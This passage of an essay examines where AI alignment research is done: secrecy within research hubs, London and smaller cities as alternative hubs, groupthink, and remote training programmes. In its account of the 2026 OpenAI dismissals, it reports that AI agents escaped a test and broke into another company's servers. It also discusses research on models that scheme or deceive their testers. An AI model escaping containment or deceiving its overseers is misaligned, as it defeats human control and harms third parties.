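A hub can raise *p*, each person's reliability, because people know each other better, but it also tends to raise *n*, the number of people who know the secret. If ten people share a secret and each is 95 per cent reliable, it has a 60 per cent chance of staying safe. If getting to know each other makes them 98 per cent reliable, the chance rises to 82 per cent. But if the secret then spreads through the same city until 30 equally reliable people know it, the chance falls to 55 per cent, below the original 60. Adding one professor in Zurich, at 95 per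 cent, to the ten people at 98 per cent would lower their chance only from 82 to 78 per cent. These reliability figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent, but a group that wants to keep a secret should worry more about how many people know it than about where they live.

The hub's social life makes it hard to keep research secret within a small group. Transformer found that nearly every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Some researchers only live with and date people from the same community. A researcher who comes home upset about a failed experiment may find it hard not to explain why to a partner who works for a competitor. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled the conflicts of interest from these relationships in good faith, but nobody has measured how often secrets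 leak this way.

As Kwa understood it, Soares and Yudkowsky feared that if the team talked to other alignment researchers, their way of thinking would spread through the community to OpenAI and speed up the development of more powerful AI there. Kwa thought they had too little evidence for this. If they were right, MIRI's neighbours were the people most likely to pass the ideas on, and it would have been safer to confide in a mathematician in Nairobi who knew nobody at OpenAI.

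Even inside its own office, MIRI did not rely on acquaintance to protect secrets. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she and her colleagues were told not to ask each other what they were working on. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people with similar ones. This may have protected secrets, but it also removed the casual exchange that is supposed to be a benefit of sharing an office.

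Trusting people on the basis of personal acquaintance favours those already in the Bay Area, as does choosing fellows through friends. When the research is secret, though, an organiser can turn someone away without having to explain why.

Conjecture thought people kept their promises mainly because a leak would permanently ruin their reputation, which mattered in a field as small as alignment. This threat works at a distance too, but it may work less well on a tenured professor with a second research subject, who could still have a career after losing their reputation in alignment.

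### An office can control devices and visitors

The best argument for working on site is that it helps protect material that somebody could copy or steal. An organisation with its own building can keep its most sensitive material on machines that never leave it, decide who comes in and notice a stranger. It has much less control over a laptop in a researcher's home in Recife.

The need for secrecy justifies a secure building, but that building could be in Toronto as easily as in San Francisco. It also counts against the kind of office that made Berkeley attractive to visitors. The Lightcone Offices, for example, were unsuitable for serious secrets because some people came only for parties.

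Locks don't protect information that people remember, or files that an employee can open but shouldn't be able to. Conjecture's policy aims to prevent accidental leaks and leaves spying to other rules. Even to prevent accidental leaks, a company has to keep track of digital permissions as well as physical access. Digital permissions were one of the points in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three of its staff.

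### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link it to outside auditors.

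The three dispute this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

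Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a joint letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

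The case is weak evidence about how location affects secrecy. The offices of OpenAI in San Francisco and METR in Berkeley are 13 miles apart, and this did not prevent a bitter dispute about what an employee could tell an auditor. If Wang is right about her email access, it would have stayed open wherever she worked. A company can quickly bar someone from its building, as when a guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out, but that does nothing about what the person already knows. However, nobody has shown that living close together caused a leak, or that remote staff would have been more careful.

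The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Some people already thought that access was too narrow. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted that the company had given information to METR and Redwood, but cited reporting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit. Both organisations are in Berkeley, so even nearby organisations see only what a company agrees to show them.

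### Sharing secrets with people who live elsewhere

An organisation can give outsiders sensitive material without asking them to move. The simplest method is a confidentiality agreement that states what they will see, whom they may tell and what they may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such terms for the outside groups that test the company's models. Conjecture lets outsiders join a secret project if they are on the project's list, and its rule does not mention where they live. Existing members can object to a new name, and a coordinator has the final say.

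Written rules can partly replace friendship as a basis for sharing secrets. Conjecture argued that two organisations can speak more freely when both know which information they may share and with whom. A written agreement also lets a stranger promise something specific. Such agreements work best for a particular dataset or model and much less well for a way of thinking, as Kwa's team found.

Academics may dislike the terms, because doctoral students need publications and a professor who signs away control over publication could spend a year on results that nobody else sees. A reasonable agreement would let the company remove dangerous details within a fixed time but not suppress conclusions it dislikes.

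For more sensitive material, a company can invite a professor to its office for a few days to read documents or run tests on its machines, with a staff member present. The professor could then write up the work at home and send it to the company for checking. This is much easier than moving, but anyone from abroad still needs permission to enter the country. A company with offices in several countries could hold some of these visits outside the United States.

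Secure remote access would let the professor work without travelling. The data stay on the company's computers, and the professor logs in to analyse them but cannot download them. The company records what the professor does and checks results before releasing them. Statistical agencies have long let academics study confidential records under similar controls. Someone could still photograph the screen, so a company might reasonably refuse to share its most dangerous material this way. But a professor who wants to know how often a model deceived its testers may need only the test records, not the model itself.

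Some checks exclude people wherever they work. US export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same room in California. The rule doesn't apply to published research or to US permanent residents. For other controlled work, an Iranian academic on a temporary visa might need a licence that an American colleague in Pittsburgh would not.

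Security clearances can be stricter still. The US normally grants them only to citizens, after a background check that can take months. If the US government began to classify alignment findings, a Swiss professor who had lived near the laboratory for ten years could still not be allowed to read them.

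## London, smaller hubs and remote programmes as alternatives

A professor in Zurich who can't move to California could spend an occasional day in London, less than two hours away by air. London is the best test of whether alignment research can support a second hub, because it already has a leading AI company, a large government institute and a shared office founded partly for people who couldn't move to the Bay Area.

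### How London grew

DeepMind started in London in 2010 and stayed after Google bought it in 2014. Much of the city's other alignment work is newer. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened its office in September 2023, and two months later Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that London had many capable researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture. London was also the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. LISA says its tenants have included Apollo Research and several training programmes, and that it has given desks to researchers employed by Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Imperial College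 London. It expected some members to come in only once or twice a week. A Cambridge professor can therefore work among alignment researchers without giving up their post or leaving their doctoral students.

LISA hosts a limited number of short-term visitors for free and charges long-term residents according to their circumstances. Its residents mostly need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, so an economist who is new to the field may need someone to vouch for them in London too.

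American AI companies have since expanded in London. Anthropic had more than 200 staff there by April 2026, including about 60 AI safety researchers, and planned an office for around 800, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI plans to make London its largest research hub outside the US* reports that OpenAI employs around 200 people in the city and will open an office for 544 in 2027. GovAI opened a London office in 2025 and ran its fellowship in both London and Washington for the first time. This demand makes London expensive for small organisations. TechRound reports that a serviced desk in King's Cross, where several AI companies have offices, averaged around £900 a month in the second quarter of 2026, which would come to about £108,000 a year for a non-profit with ten staff.

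The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's staff at roughly 100 and its government funding at £360 million. AISI counts more than 100 technical staff alone. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

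AISI also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so London, like the Bay Area, has unpublished knowledge that the professor in Zurich can't see.

Anthropic's London office and AISI together have at least 160 technical and safety staff. Many of those at AISI study cyberattacks or biological weapons rather than alignment, but Google DeepMind and LISA's tenants add more researchers. Nobody has published a total for the city, but there are clearly enough researchers to make London a hub.

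### Whom London lets in

According to AISI's *Careers* page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. So a Nigerian professor can apply even if the United States would bar them from a three-month visit. Non-technical jobs follow civil service nationality rules, which favour some people whom American rules do not. A Kenyan qualifies as a Commonwealth citizen, while a Brazilian or an American would usually need permanent residence in Britain. Some jobs also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level.

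AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, far less than an AI company would offer but more than most British professors earn. Staff can work from government offices in six other cities, including Edinburgh and Cardiff, which could help someone whose partner works in one of them.

The Global Talent visa suits researchers who don't want to depend on one employer, because it lets them change jobs freely. Their partners can also work, which the partners of O-1 visa holders in the United States cannot. The Home Office (2026) left the fee at £766 in April, but most applicants also have to pay a health surcharge in advance for every year of their stay. The Royal Society's *Summary of visa costs analysis 2025* (2025) puts the upfront cost for a family of four at £21,174 for five years, of which £3,064 is visa fees. The total could be most of a year's salary for the lecturer in Recife.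 With the surcharge included, the visa costs about nine times the average for equivalent visas in other leading science countries. An employer can reimburse these costs, but a researcher without an employer has to pay them personally.

ARENA, a five-week course in technical AI safety held at LISA, gives some idea of who comes to London. The May 2026 course had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished it. Twelve of them held doctorates or were working towards one, and they included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. But many hoped to leave academia for AI safety, so the course does less for a professor who wants to stay at a university. Participants came from Britain, the EU, North America, India and Argentina. None came from Africa, though that could be chance in such a small group.

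London is of very little help to people who are tied to a place in the United States. The parent in Chicago would find it harder to spend three months in London than in Berkeley.

### Local offices for people with settled lives

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes opening offices in cities that have plenty of technology workers but no AI safety hub, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. A local office could house new organisations, academics, students and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere. It could also run talks and help newcomers meet people in the field.

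The proposal is mainly for mid-career people. A new graduate can try Berkeley for a year, but a 45-year-old engineer with a mortgage and two children in Denver probably can't, however convinced they are that the work matters. If there were an alignment employer in Denver, the engineer could change jobs without moving. Someone who wanted to found an organisation could also do so at home, among people who took the idea seriously.

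All seven cities are in North America, so the plan would help few people whom American visa rules exclude.

The proposal also lists four arguments against new hubs. Setting up a good hub takes a lot of time from people who could be doing other valuable work. It is also expensive, although the field doesn't generally lack money. An office needs a local community to fill it, but that community may not be able to grow without an office. Finally, new hubs might draw people away from the Bay Area, London and Washington, and the field might lose more from being less concentrated than it gains from including people who can't move.

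Organisers can reduce the first three problems by starting in rented rooms, as Lightcone did in Berkeley. A group in Denver could rent six desks for six months and give them up if nobody came. One reader of the proposal thought that Boston should already have had a hub but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum.

### Would new hubs weaken the old one?

A new hub's net effect depends on where its members would otherwise have worked. Suppose a researcher produces 0.5 units of work alone at home, 1 unit in a Denver office and 1.2 units in Berkeley. The office adds 0.5 units for each member who would have stayed at home and loses 0.2 for each who would have moved to Berkeley, so it increases total output as long as no more than 71 per cent of its members would have moved. If the Denver office raises output only to 0.6 units, that limit falls to 14 per cent.

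These numbers are invented, and they don't count what researchers in Berkeley lose when a colleague goes elsewhere. Still, they suggest that an office in Denver should first try to recruit people with families and mortgages, and shouldn't try hard to keep a new graduate who wants to go to California.

Effective altruists had a similar argument on their online forum in 2022. One writer urged those in the United States to centre their community on the East Coast, which had more leading universities, shorter journeys between cities and some cheaper cities, but accepted that people working on AI should stay centred on the Bay Area. One reader thought the case for keeping AI work there was overwhelming, since people in the Bay Area could influence the leading companies and recruit their engineers. Another replied that DeepMind was mostly in London and that Google and Meta had researchers in many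 places.

The argument for staying near the companies supports London much better now than it did in 2022, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded there, but it doesn't support Denver. Living near a company can help someone who wants to influence it, because they can get to know its staff and change their minds over time. Living nearby matters less for testing models, as AISI's work on Mythos shows, or for research that uses only published models.

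Readers also asked about funding. New organisations outside the Bay Area would be farther from funders, which would most affect people who rely on introductions.

One participant found Boston's community more relaxed than the Bay Area's, where it was fairly clear who belonged to the elite with access to the best workspaces. The same person expected Boston to become just as hierarchical once it had a sought-after office. A new hub can spare people from relocating but still be just as hard for outsiders to join.

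### Groupthink

Concentration might also make research worse by making researchers too alike. People who share offices, friends and funders hear the same arguments, so they may all make the same mistake without anyone nearby noticing. Agreement among ten of them may therefore be little better evidence than agreement between two.

Transformer cites the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability as an example. Some language researchers complained that newcomers paid little attention to mainstream academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own work in the field. Coefficient Giving provides most of Transformer's funding and also funds the circle of researchers Transformer criticises, which makes the criticism more credible than it would be from a rival.

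But this example is weak evidence about the Bay Area in particular, since researchers in London took up the subject too. ARENA devotes a week to it, with speakers from Google DeepMind, and more participants chose that week as their favourite than any other. It can also be reasonable for researchers to rush into a promising subject and later partly abandon it.

Transformer's other example concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. A 2025 paper compared this research to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. It warned that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. Both sides of this dispute are partly based in London. The paper's lead author, Christopher Summerfield,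 is a research director at AISI, and Apollo Research has published some of the best-known work on scheming.

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* claims that British and Bay Area researchers already have distinct priorities, and that debate between them improves the work of both. It gives no examples, and there are reasons to doubt that the two groups are very independent. The trustees of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) include Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI in Berkeley (Charity Commission, *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*). Some of LISA's money has come from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of Berkeley's organisations, which granted it £640,000 over two years (*London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space*) and another £1,268,000 (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025).

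AISI is probably more independent, because the British government pays for it and it recruits from intelligence agencies and universities as well as AI companies. This suggests a hub's funders and staff affect its independence more than its distance from Berkeley. If an office in Denver relied on Coefficient Giving and hired only MATS graduates, its staff might think much like researchers in Berkeley. An organiser who wants different ideas should recruit a few people from the local university who have never read LessWrong.

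The evidence for groupthink is suggestive but weak. Nobody seems to have compared the topics and citations of alignment papers from different cities, as Catalini did for laboratories in Paris. Even if researchers in the Bay Area are unusually alike, they might have been alike before they moved there.

### SPAR and AI Safety Camp

Remote programmes avoid the need for a hub. The largest is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, where newcomers work part-time with a mentor on a three-month project. SPAR (2025) announced an online event to present more than 40 projects that spring, and said major machine learning conferences had accepted some of the work. A year later, SPAR offered more than 130 projects.

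Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, reports that applications for a later round in 2026 reached 6,000, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one in eleven, so places are hard to get even though participants don't need to travel.

Established academics may find SPAR more useful as mentors than as students. SPAR says that mentors choose to give between two and ten hours a week, and that it typically looks for mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student. The lecturer in Recife might lead a project this way, with assistants in several countries, without a visa or leave from teaching, but would still need to know enough about AI safety to propose a good project.

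AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, also runs online projects for small teams. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects for the January 2026 camp, each requiring about ten hours a week. It also reports that alumni of all the camps have found 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers because of the camp. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp. Some participants were already interested in AI safety and might have joined the field anyway.

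AI Safety Camp has certainly mattered to some people. An Apollo Research employee, replying to *Funding case*, an appeal on the camp's behalf, wrote that the sixth camp had brought them into the field, that their project there still influenced Apollo's research, and that five of their colleagues were also alumni. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* found only eight papers on a list of the camp's output, but argued that the number of papers was a poor guide to a programme's value.

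The gap between the camp's 5 to 10 per cent and the 75 per cent of MATS alumni who work in the field doesn't show that remote programmes hardly work, because the two figures measure different things. Arb estimated how many researchers the camp had added, while MATS counts everyone who now has a relevant job. MATS also chooses people who are further along and gives them 480 hours of full-time research, compared with perhaps 130 at the camp. Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes, but that total includes its university groups and other projects, so it doesn't give a success rate for SPAR.

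ARENA's job figures are also hard to compare. Six of its 26 participants had confirmed AI safety jobs by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it started. Two others were in hiring rounds that resulted directly from their time at ARENA and LISA.

A specialist in programme evaluation reviewed 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. SPAR is now large enough to make one. People who barely got in should be much like people who barely missed, so a difference in their later careers would show what the programme had added. It would not show whether participants would have gained more in an office.

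Participants' views on remote and in-person programmes conflict. Past members of AI Safety Camp told one interviewer that they would probably prefer the online version, but they had not tried both. At ARENA, participants rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. One said they had heard of opportunities they would otherwise have missed. Four found the office too crowded to concentrate properly. People who have only worked remotely can't easily tell what they would have learned from these conversations, so they may have missed something even if they were satisfied.

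### Workshops, travel grants and open drafts

Kairos runs the largest remote programme but also believes strongly in meeting in person. It considers short workshops the best way it knows to move people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each, and plans others for people in mid-career. Kairos was announcing $50 million in new funding at the time and had good reason to praise its own programmes, but little reason to favour workshops over its cheaper online work.

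ML4Good (2026) runs camps in Britain and France that last about nine days and take around 20 people. Teaching, housing and meals are free, and some participants can get help with travel. Someone with a job could attend during an ordinary holiday.

These workshops mostly aim to change people's careers. A professor who intends to keep a university post would benefit more from a workshop that helps them find a co-author. In the Harvard experiment, even 90 minutes in the same room made people more likely to find one. The organisers should therefore invite established academics alongside people already working on alignment, and give them time to plan a project together instead of a few days of introductory lectures.

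Travel grants could pay for repeated visits once a project has started. If a week in Berkeley costs $4,000, the roughly $1.65 million that LISA received in 2025 would pay for about 400 such visits. Visits aren't necessarily a better use of the money, since LISA's office serves people every day, but they are a cheap way to bring in academics who already have salaries and desks. Travel grants can't help people who are refused visas, so some meetings need to take place outside the United States. The Foresight Institute, for example, accepts concentrated working visits to its Berlin hub as a form of in-person membership, and grants under its 2026 call were typically $30,000 to $100,000. A professor from Zurich could make such visits between terms.

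Publishing internal drafts would cost less than any of this. An organisation could open its working documents to outside comments after a month, unless somebody judged them dangerous. Authors wouldn't have to turn them into conference papers, which was the work Krueger's critics mainly complained about, but strangers might see their mistakes or use their ideas first. The postdoc in Nairobi could then read an argument while it was still being developed and point out an error, without needing a visa, a fellowship or permission from a head of department.

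Drafts don't provide introductions, however. Kairos is testing a database called Talent Commons, where organisations can share information about job applicants and past programme participants who consent. An employer in Berkeley could use it to find a strong SPAR participant in Nairobi without knowing anyone who had met them. But the database won't include a professor who has never applied for a job or programme in the field, so somebody will still have to read that professor's papers.
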